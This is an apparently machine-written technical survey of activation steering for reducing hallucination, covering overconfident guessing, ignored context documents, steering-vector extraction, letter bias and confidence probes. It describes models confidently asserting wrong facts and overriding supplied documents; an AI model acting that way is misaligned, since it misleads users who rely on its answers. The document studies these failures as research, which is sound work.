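# Steering language models away from hallucination: finding and changing the activation directions behind overconfidence and ignored context

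## Two kinds of hallucination and what it means to steer a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this stored knowledge the model's parametric knowledge, or its memory. Hallucination is output that is false or that the prompt does not support. Steering is one way to reduce it. While the model writes, a researcher changes some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, without changing its weights.

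### A wrong guess and an ignored document

A question in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first failure. The question is about the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, and the correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A model that does not know this value may write "28.0 million Btu per short ton", or it may reply that it is not certain of the value without a reliable table. The first reply is a factual error with no sign of doubt in its wording, and the second is an abstention.

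The other kind of hallucination is a faithfulness error, in which the prompt contains the answer but the model gives a different one. Suppose a user pastes in a press release announcing that a firm has moved its head office from Leeds to Bristol, then asks where the head office is. The model answers "Leeds" because its training text placed the firm there. This kind of disagreement between a document and what the model learned in training is called a knowledge conflict.

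*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, tests the two kinds of hallucination with different data. It calls output that contradicts the input intrinsic hallucination, and measures it with passages that go against well-known facts, are inconsistent, or do not contain the answer. Extrinsic hallucination is output with no support in the prompt or the training data, and the benchmark measures it with questions drawn from Wikipedia.

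The distinction matters because the fix for one kind of hallucination can make the other worse. In the Bristol case, the model should rely less on memory. In the coal-coke case, it should admit that it does not know, and steering it towards the prompt does not help because the prompt contains no document. If a search step had supplied a distractor passage about coal that listed the heating value of some other fuel, the same steering could make the model copy the wrong number. Steering towards abstention may make the model decline to name Bristol even when the press release is in the prompt. Documents can also be wrong, in which case an answer that is faithful to the document is factually incorrect.

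### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a test of the first failure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, gives each model difficult factual questions with no documents and no tools. As Jackson and colleagues describe the procedure, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *i* incorrect replies, *p* partially correct ones and *a* abstentions, the hallucination rate is

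*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

In words, it is the share of the questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed, and guessed wrong.

The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Leading models' rates on it vary widely. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

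These figures are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42%, and its wrong answers make up a little under 5% of the whole test. Carbon is ten points more accurate than Argon but guesses more often when it fails. The contrast is greater for GPT-6.2 Astra. Only Claude Fable 5.2 has higher accuracy, yet Astra guesses on more than half of the questions it gets wrong or leaves out. Jackson and colleagues found the same pattern a year earlier, when GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy at 39% but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Comparing those rates with the 2026 rates would not measure progress, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since dropped saturated and public questions, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones.

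Argon's 4% result shows that a strong model can mostly avoid guessing. The test supplies no documents, so it doesn't measure whether a model ignores them.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Changing what a model computes requires knowing where the computation happens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes that architecture in a way that is well suited to steering.

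The model first turns every token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each token position then passes through the model's layers in order. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

Each layer contains two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions. In the press-release example, it is attention that can carry "Bristol" from the middle of the document to the position where the answer begins. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Leaving out the MLP, Li and colleagues write the update at layer *l* as

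*x*<sub>*l*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*l*</sub> + Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *Q*<sub>*h*</sub> Att<sub>*h*</sub>(*P*<sub>*h*</sub> *x*<sub>*l*</sub>).

Each head *h* uses *P* to compress the stream into a smaller space, exchanges information with other positions (Att), and uses *Q* to write the result back at full size. The sum runs over all the heads in the layer. After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

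Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives, so a researcher can add a vector to them too. A vector added at layer 13 reaches layer 14 in the same form as the model's own output from that layer. Researchers often take their measurements at the last position because, as *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains, attention has by then given that position access to all the text before it.

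### Properties as directions

Adding a vector only helps if some vector represents the property one wants to change. This assumption rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models encode at least some high-level properties as directions in activation space. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to older work on word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen".

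If a direction *v* does go with a property, three operations follow. The dot product of an activation with *v* reads how strongly the property is present. Adding a multiple of *v*,

*x*′ = *x* + α*v*,

raises or lowers it, with the steering strength α setting the amount and its sign deciding which way. Directional ablation subtracts whatever component the activation already has along *v*, so that the reading drops to zero. Researchers usually get *v* by comparing activations on two contrasting sets of examples.

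The hypothesis has a weak form, that some properties are linear, and a strong form, that all of them are. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much better support for the weak form. Simple linear classifiers can recover parts of speech, named entities and something like truth from activations, but other information, such as the state of the board in a game, is encoded in a highly non-linear way. So "about to guess" and "about to ignore the document" may not be directions at all, and researchers have to look for each one.

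Superposition also complicates steering. Networks seem to represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the feature directions must overlap. Moving an activation along one direction can therefore change several properties at once, and combining two interventions can amplify or cancel an effect.

### Why not prompt or retrain instead?

A written instruction is the easiest remedy to apply. The usual more intensive one is finetuning, which means further training on examples of good behaviour. One reason to change the model's activations instead is that they sometimes already contain the right information. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers, to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The probes beat the model's written answers by 40% in accuracy. That comparison somewhat overstates the probes' advantage, because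 a probe choosing between "true" and "false" can get half its cases right by guessing, while a model writing free text can't. Still, the best single probe reached 83.3%, far above chance, on questions that the model mostly answered falsely.

Unlike the alternatives, steering can also be adjusted with one number, α, which turns the effect up, down or off and leaves the original model unchanged. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, produced a steering vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while finetuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The saving is minor at that scale, but it would matter more for a large model, because finding a vector requires only running the model forwards, without the backward passes that make training use so much memory.

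Prompting can work better than steering. When Li and colleagues limited every method to 5% of the questions in their benchmark, LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% at baseline, 43.5% with steering, and 49.5% with worked examples in the prompt. Combining steering with the examples raised the score to 51.4%.

### The three papers of 2023

Three papers from 2023 set the pattern for later work, and all of them included hallucination or truthfulness among their targets.

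Inference-time intervention came first, in June. Li and colleagues took TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and rearranged it into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. They trained one probe for every attention head. Many probes did no better than chance, so the intervention altered only the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in the main setting. At each new token, it shifted the output of those heads in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones.

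On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The model did give that reply more often as α grew, and the main score rose and then fell. On Vicuna, another finetuned LLaMA, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the main score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the main score by the share of true answers shows that the informative share fell from about 93% to about 84%.

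In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading a property from activations and controlling it. Their best-known results come from reading, on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. Three sizes of Llama 2 averaged 32.3% under the standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Choosing answers by their position along a truthfulness direction raised the average to between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. Asking the model how true each answer was gave an average of 47.2%, and for the middle-sized model this worked about as well as the direction. Zou and colleagues caution that a good reading is only a correlation, and that a direction that reads a property well may fail to control it.

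They also distinguish truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means asserting what the model internally represents as true. Steering can plausibly help when a model has the right answer but writes a different one. When the model lacks the fact, as in the coal coke example, no direction can supply the 24.8, and steering can at most move the model towards abstaining.

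In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition. They applied it to seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, including hallucination, for which GPT-4 wrote the two-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once ending with the letter of the hallucinated answer and once with the letter of the other answer. The steering vector is the average difference in activations between the two versions. On 50 new questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the hallucinated answer an average probability of 0.54. Adding the vector raised this by 0.24, to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered it by half as much, to 0.42. A system prompt against hallucination lowered the probability to 0.47 on its own, and combining the prompt with subtraction gave 0.42, no better than subtraction alone. Larger multipliers made free-form answers noticeably worse, so the researchers used small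 ones.

### What has changed since

The early method adds the same vector to every prompt's activations. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that this ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same α can leave two prompts with quite different amounts of it. Newer methods either remove the existing component and set it to a chosen level, or intervene only when the activations resemble those of a target case.

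Researchers have also begun to measure the side effects of steering properly. Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, targeting bias, harmful output and hallucination, and measured the effects on ten behaviours they had not targeted, including sycophancy, reasoning and moral judgement. No method was best in every case. Success depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, and poor combinations badly disrupted the other behaviours.

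Most studies of steering against hallucination use small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* goes up to 70 billion parameters, but it studies refusal, not hallucination. Steering requires what Bartoszcze and colleagues call white-box access, the ability to read and overwrite activations while the model runs. The companies that sell GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon do not offer that to customers, so outside researchers cannot run the same experiments on those three models. They could do so on some others that Jackson and colleagues tested, such as the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

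## Extracting a direction from contrasting examples

To steer a model towards a supplied document, a researcher first needs a vector associated with following the document. The researcher usually starts with pairs of examples that differ in this property, such as press-release prompts that the model answers with "Bristol" and similar prompts that it answers with "Leeds". The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activation at one layer and one token position, and computes a direction from the two groups of activations. Before steering, the researcher then chooses the layer and the strength α using examples that were not used to compute the direction.

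### Computing and applying the direction

Write *h* for an activation, with a plus sign for examples that show the property and a minus sign for examples that do not. Over *N* pairs, the difference in means is

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup> − *h*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>) = μ<sup>+</sup> − μ<sup>−</sup>,

where μ<sup>+</sup> and μ<sup>−</sup> are the averages of the two groups.

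A linear probe instead learns weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*P*(+ | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>),

is high for one group and low for the other. The weights *w* then serve as the direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, explains why the two directions can differ. The difference in means depends only on the two averages, while a probe also takes account of how the activations spread around them, so it often separates the groups better. Better separation does not guarantee better steering. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, trained probes on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and the best one told two labels apart with 78.5% accuracy. Steering at the heads that the probes picked out still did not raise the score of the target label.

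A third option is to optimise the vector on target answers. Given prompts *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and desired answers *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, training looks for the vector

*v* = argmax<sub>*v*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h* + α*v*),

which makes those answers as likely as possible. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, describe a method of this kind, ReFT-R1, whose target answers come from the model itself when an instruction asks for the behaviour. They also train vectors to reproduce the activations that the instruction causes. Both kinds of training need backward passes.

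Whatever the source of *v*, the researcher can then replace *h* with *h* + α*v* or ablate the direction. In symbols, directional ablation is

*h*′ = *h* − ((*h* · *v*)/(*v* · *v*)) *v*.

Siu and colleagues also include an affine version of ablation, which removes the component along *v* and then adds back the minus group's average component.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, activations have only two coordinates. Two prompts on which the model follows the context give activations (3,1) and (2,2), and two on which it ignores the context give (0,1) and (1,2). The group averages are (2.5,1.5) and (0.5,1.5), so the difference in means is (2,0). The second coordinate varies within each group but has the same average in both, so it contributes nothing to this difference.

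A new prompt gives the state (0.5,1). Suppose the model's probability of following the context is σ(first coordinate − 1). For this state, the probability is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. Adding half the direction (α = 0.5) moves the state to (1.5,1), which raises the probability to 0.62. Ablating the direction instead sets the first coordinate to zero, which lowers the probability to 0.27.

Suppose the researcher had subtracted the groups in the opposite order and called the result, (−2,0), the context-ignoring direction. Ablating it gives the same state, (0,1), because the two vectors lie on the same line. Removing the "context-ignoring direction" makes the model ignore the context more often, because ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, and even the context-ignoring group averages 0.5. Ablation does the same to every other state, so (3,1) falls from 0.88 to 0.27 while (−1,1) rises from 0.12 to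 0.27. The affine version would put back the 0.5 and leave the new prompt at 0.38.

The S-shaped curve in this example has some experimental support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as narcissism. Within a limited range of α, the log-odds of the target answer changed in proportion to α, so the probability followed σ. A formula with four fitted constants, based on α and the number of examples in the prompt, predicted held-out probabilities, averaged over many prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The pattern did not hold at large steering strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

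### Differences that do not belong in the vector

Anything that differs systematically between the two groups affects the difference in means. If every context-following example contains a long press release and every context-ignoring example is a bare question, the vector partly encodes prompt length and the presence of a document. If one group's answers are single words and the other's are full sentences, it partly encodes answer format.

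Multiple-choice pairs avoid most of this, because the two versions of a question differ only in the final letter, but the letter itself then becomes a source of bias. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised whether A or B stood for the target answer, so that the effect of the letters should cancel in the average. Even so, steering worked better towards A on some datasets and towards B on others. The letter affected how far steering moved the answer, which is different from the preference for one letter that a model may have before steering. Researchers can correct for that preference, but balancing the data did not remove the effect on steering.

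Gao and colleagues isolated the role of the letter by changing which label each letter stood for at test time. Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviours in social settings and labels each one taboo, normal or expected. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They computed difference-in-means vectors from prompts that listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected. They then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and asked new questions with the labels reassigned, for example with A as expected, B as taboo and C as normal. A vector from taboo to expected should now favour A over B if it acts on meaning, but should still favour C over A if it acts on the letter.

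Averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering shifted probability more towards the original letter than towards the original meaning. Under the original lettering, it raised the log of the ratio between the target's and the source's probabilities by 4.63, which multiplies the ratio by about 100. Under the five other letterings, the shift towards the original letters was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

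Gao and colleagues then varied the order of the options and replaced A, B, C with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. This separates an option's label (first, second or third in its series) from its line on the page. The table gives the average shifts in the same log-ratio units.

| Model | Towards the original meaning | Towards the original letter or its counterpart | Towards the original line |
|---|---|---|---|
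| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The letter mattered most in three of the four models, while in Qwen the meaning did. Changing the kind of label weakened the letter effect in all four. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B, C to 0.97 with X, Y, Z and 0.32 with numbers.

A small part of each vector produces nearly all of this effect. The researchers found the directions in which a tiny change to the activation most raises one letter's score over another's. They then split the steering vector into the part that lies in the space those directions span and the remainder. The first part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder, with the other 84.6%, kept 1.0%.

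The result also depends on the task. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the letter effect was again larger in every model except Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the meaning effect was larger on average under all five new letterings. That test used middle layers instead of later ones, which may explain part of the difference.

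### Before the answer or within it

Researchers can extract a direction from the model's activations just before it answers or from its activations while it answers. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared the two on free text in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models to mention a topic, adopt a style, refuse, or give wrong or nonsensical answers, and counted a success only if the text stayed readable. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over the tokens of an answer that displayed it. Both figures are the best over many layers and steering strengths, so they overstate what one setting fixed in advance would achieve, but the ranking held when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions.

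They conclude that a good vector comes from states in which the model is about to produce the behaviour. Tasks such as naming antonyms support this, because the model has finished the task once the answer appears. Activations from just before the model wrote "small" as the opposite of "big" steered far better than activations from text that already contained the answer. This suggests taking the activations for a context-following vector at the token just before the model names Bristol or Leeds. It would also explain the letter effect on NormBank, since a model about to answer a lettered question is about to write a letter.

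Taking the vector much earlier doesn't solve the letter problem. When Gao and colleagues took it from the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%, but the shift towards the meaning was also close to zero.

The state before the answer also contains the chat format, the question and the opening words of the reply. To remove these, Ye and colleagues use what they call tail subtraction: they run the model again on only the final question and the opening words, without the instruction and examples that call for the behaviour, and subtract the resulting state. In Gemma-2-9B, this raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60% with ordinary contrasting examples to 86%. The gains were smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (from 35% to 55%) and Qwen2.5-7B (from 58% to 73%).

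An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), found that position made little difference. It built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some read at the answer token and some at the token just before it. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which is nearly a right angle, yet they steered about equally well. The experiment used one model, Llama 2, and measured only the shift between two fixed answers. It is harder to make a model write a whole readable text with the right property, which may be why position made more difference in Ye and colleagues' work.

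### Choosing the layer and the strength

Most researchers choose the layer by building a vector at each candidate layer, steering the model with it on held-out questions and keeping the layer that scores best. Tan and colleagues did this on a tenth of each dataset and found that the best layer was nearly the same for every behaviour, layer 13 in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Siu and colleagues searched over both the layer, from 25% to 80% of the way through the model, and the steering strength, in whole numbers from −3 to 3. For most methods, they discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much.

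A sweep can pick the wrong layer if it tests steering only with the original answer letters. On NormBank, with those letters and vectors of equal length, steering had a larger effect three-quarters of the way through the models (0.305 on a scale of probability differences) than halfway through (0.238), so a sweep would favour the later layer. When the letters changed, however, the shift towards the original meaning was about 0.13 at the halfway layer and close to zero at the later one.

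The separation of the two groups is another possible criterion, and it needs no steered answers. Braun projects the activations onto *v* and computes

*d*′ = |*m*<sup>+</sup> − *m*<sup>−</sup>| / √((*s*<sub>+</sub>² + *s*<sub>−</sub>²)/2),

where *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. In the worked example the first coordinates are 3 and 2 in one group and 0 and 1 in the other. The means are 2 apart and each variance is 0.25, so *d*′ is 4. Across 36 datasets, Braun found that behaviours with a higher *d*′ were easier to steer and had fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. All of those measurements come from layer 13, so they do not establish that the layer with the highest *d*′ is the best one to steer. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one layer or a few, which makes a direct test of the layer hard to avoid.

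The size of the change depends on both the strength α and the vector's length, or norm. In the worked example, α = 0.5 along (2,0) makes the same change as α = 1 along (1,0). Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to the same length, and Gao and colleagues did so before comparing layers. Once there are enough examples, adding more changes the vector's direction less. For most of Braun's datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500.

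Most methods also apply the same α at every token, which is unlike the effect of an instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and found large differences at some tokens and hardly any at others. Their own method computes the strength from the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + α max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) *v*.

It outperformed constant-strength methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them.

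### Random vectors and shuffled groups

Any large enough change to an activation can alter the answer, so a steering result needs a comparison with vectors unrelated to the property. The usual control is a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector. For their main results, Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of five such random vectors from the steering effect.

This control is lenient because a random vector in thousands of dimensions mostly points in directions along which real activations hardly vary. A stricter control builds the random vector from random combinations of real activations. Gao and colleagues confined such vectors to the letter-sensitive part of the space. These vectors changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the real component did (0.091 against 0.103 on a measure of distance between distributions), but they shifted the balance towards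 the target letter by only 0.009, against 0.207 for the real component, so the shift depended on the specific direction and not only on the size of the disturbance.

Another control recomputes the vector after randomly moving examples between the two groups. Changing only which examples are paired has no effect, because the difference in means does not depend on the pairing. In the worked example, pairing (3,1) with (1,2) and (2,2) with (0,1) still gives (2,0). If the researcher swaps the labels in a random half of many pairs, the differences largely cancel and leave a short vector. The researcher then has to scale that vector up to the original norm to make the comparison fair.

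Other vectors can have the same effect as one that beats both controls, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small α*v* to the activation changes the model's output scores by about α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how sensitive the outputs are to the activation. If a nonzero vector *u* has *Ju* = 0, then *v* + *u* has the same effect as *v*, even though *v* + *u* and *v* can point in quite different directions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding a random vector at right angles to *v* changed the scores for traits such as politeness by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations.

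Venkatesh and Kurapath also computed a second vector from the same examples, using the direction along which the activations varied most. Its cosine similarity with the difference in means ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores under the two vectors differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because two vectors that both had very little effect would also give similar scores. Other experiments, such as interchange tests, are needed to test whether the model itself uses a given direction. Interchange tests copy part of an activation from one prompt's run into another's.

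### Reliability across inputs

Steering can work on average and still backfire on many inputs. Tan and colleagues measured this on 40 datasets by steering each question at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitting a line to the change in the target answer's score. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer on that question. On several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The letter bias accounted for much of the variation on some datasets but little on others.

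Braun and colleagues found that steering lowered the target answer's score on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This count includes decreases too small to change the answer, so the share of answers that steering makes worse may be much lower. The failures were partly predictable, because steering worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed the same way and when the two groups separated clearly along the vector. In the worked example, the pair differences are (3,0) and (1,0), which point in exactly the same direction. When the differences point in many directions, their average still gives a vector, but no single direction represents the behaviour well. A researcher can check how closely the differences align before steering.

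Vectors also lose some of their effect when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer on plain prompts mostly remained easy to steer, but the average effect was smaller, especially in Qwen. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because steering is meant to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

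Multiple-choice scores also don't reliably predict what a model writes. Gao and colleagues took the hallucination, refusal and sycophancy vectors from the 2023 work on contrastive activation addition and used them to steer Llama 2 as it answered open questions. Three language models then rated the replies from 0 to 10 for each behaviour. The refusal vector had a large effect on which of two lettered answers the model chose, but it did not increase refusals in open text. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy on the multiple-choice test but raised the rating of open replies by 1.11 points. The hallucination vector increased hallucination on both tests, by 1.60 points in open text.

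## What an overconfidence direction measures

A steering vector reflects whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples used to compute it, and overconfident answers can be grouped in several ways. A researcher could sort answers like "28.0 million Btu per short ton", a wrong answer to the coal-coke question, by how sure the model says it is, by whether they are correct, or by whether the model has stored any facts about the subject. If the prompt includes a document, the researcher could also sort them by whether the document contains the answer. Answers that are alike in one of these properties often differ in another, and steering with a vector for one property may leave the others unchanged.

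### Stated confidence

The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a rating. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces where that rating forms in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The model might evaluate the answer only when it reaches the colon, or it might evaluate it right after the answer and retrieve the result later.

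The evidence favours early evaluation. Steering at the line break changed the rating most in layers 21 to 25, and steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activation from a question with a low rating into the run for a question with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

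To trace how information moves between the two positions, they blocked attention in a shorter prompt. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Most ratings still did not change, so the line break is probably not the only route.

The rating also reflects more than the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in ratings, while the line-break activation at layer 40 explained 38%. Steering the evaluation can change the stated confidence in "28.0 million Btu" but not the figure itself, because the evaluation comes after the answer.

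Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to solve a problem, without solving it. Eleven versions of the prompt, some urging caution and others self-trust, produced a wide range of ratings for the same problems. They steered the ratings with a vector that is the average difference between the activations for high and low ratings, rescaled to the length of a typical activation.

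On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, Llama's average rating was 45.3 without steering, 18.2 at α = −0.75 and 85.8 at α = 0.75. Steering had much less effect on Qwen on TruthfulQA, where the same range of α moved the rating from 52.6 to 64.1. Vectors from MATH also shifted ratings on three other benchmarks. Vectors from the base models worked in the versions finetuned to follow instructions, and for Llama, α = −0.75 cut the rating from 87.8 to 11.4. A fixed shift does not make ratings more accurate, because it applies whether or not the model can solve the problem.

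### The likelihood of being correct

Miao and Ungar measured how likely the model was to be correct with a separate prompt that did not mention confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share that were right. A linear probe then predicted this share from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on held-out questions, and a similar probe for stated confidence explained up to 85% of the variance in ratings.

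The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Comparing two single vectors can miss an overlap, so Miao and Ungar also found ten directions each for confidence and accuracy. Removing the ten accuracy directions from the activations left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%.

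The angle depends on the method and the prompt. When the directions were computed from differences in means instead of probes, the cosine similarity rose to 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. It fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. However, their prompt asks for the rating first, and they take the activations from the end of the prompt, so the reversal appears before the model has written any reasoning.

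They then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating. The probe's estimate for a question serves as the target, and a curve fitted on other questions gives the α that produces that rating on average. To measure calibration, they used the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n*<sub>*b*</sub>/*N*) |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|,

where each bin *b* holds *n*<sub>*b*</sub> of the *N* answers, grouped by stated confidence. If a model rates 100 answers at 90% and gets 60 right, the error is 30 points. On MATH, steering reduced the error from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. SteerConf, a method that combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts, had errors of 46.3, 24.3 and 19.5.

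In this procedure, the probe estimates accuracy, and steering only makes the model express that estimate. Miao and Ungar do not compare the procedure with simply showing the user the probe's estimate. The model answers in a separate run without steering, so it makes as many mistakes as before. When they steered confidence while the model was also solving the problem, its accuracy fell.

A correctness probe may also work only on the kind of question it was trained on. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA, but probes trained on one dataset scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Training on several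 datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers supplied the answers, so these scores may not hold for text that the model writes itself.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence predicts its later behaviour. The model answers a question and rates its confidence in the answer. Later, it sees the answer again and either commits to it, which sends it to a fictional user, or replies "I don't know". The rating prompt does not mention this later choice.

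Kumaran tested eight models, four of them reasoning models. The rating predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option did not show this gap. In the non-reasoning models, the average difference was 0.015, indistinguishable from zero.

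If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below some threshold, the rating will predict abstention better than correctness, even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. This could explain the gap, so Kumaran removed the part of the rating that the option's probability could predict. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. The test assumes that the option's probability captures most of the evidence about correctness, which is less plausible for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text.

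The activations show a similar split. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.01.

Kumaran also tested whether stated confidence affects abstention independently of option probabilities. The vector *c* is the difference in mean activations between answers with high and low confidence ratings, and *p* is the same difference between answers with high and low option probabilities. In layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4, *c* and *p* had cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48, so they shared a component. Removing the component of *c* along *p* leaves the part specific to stated confidence, *c*<sub>⊥</sub>.

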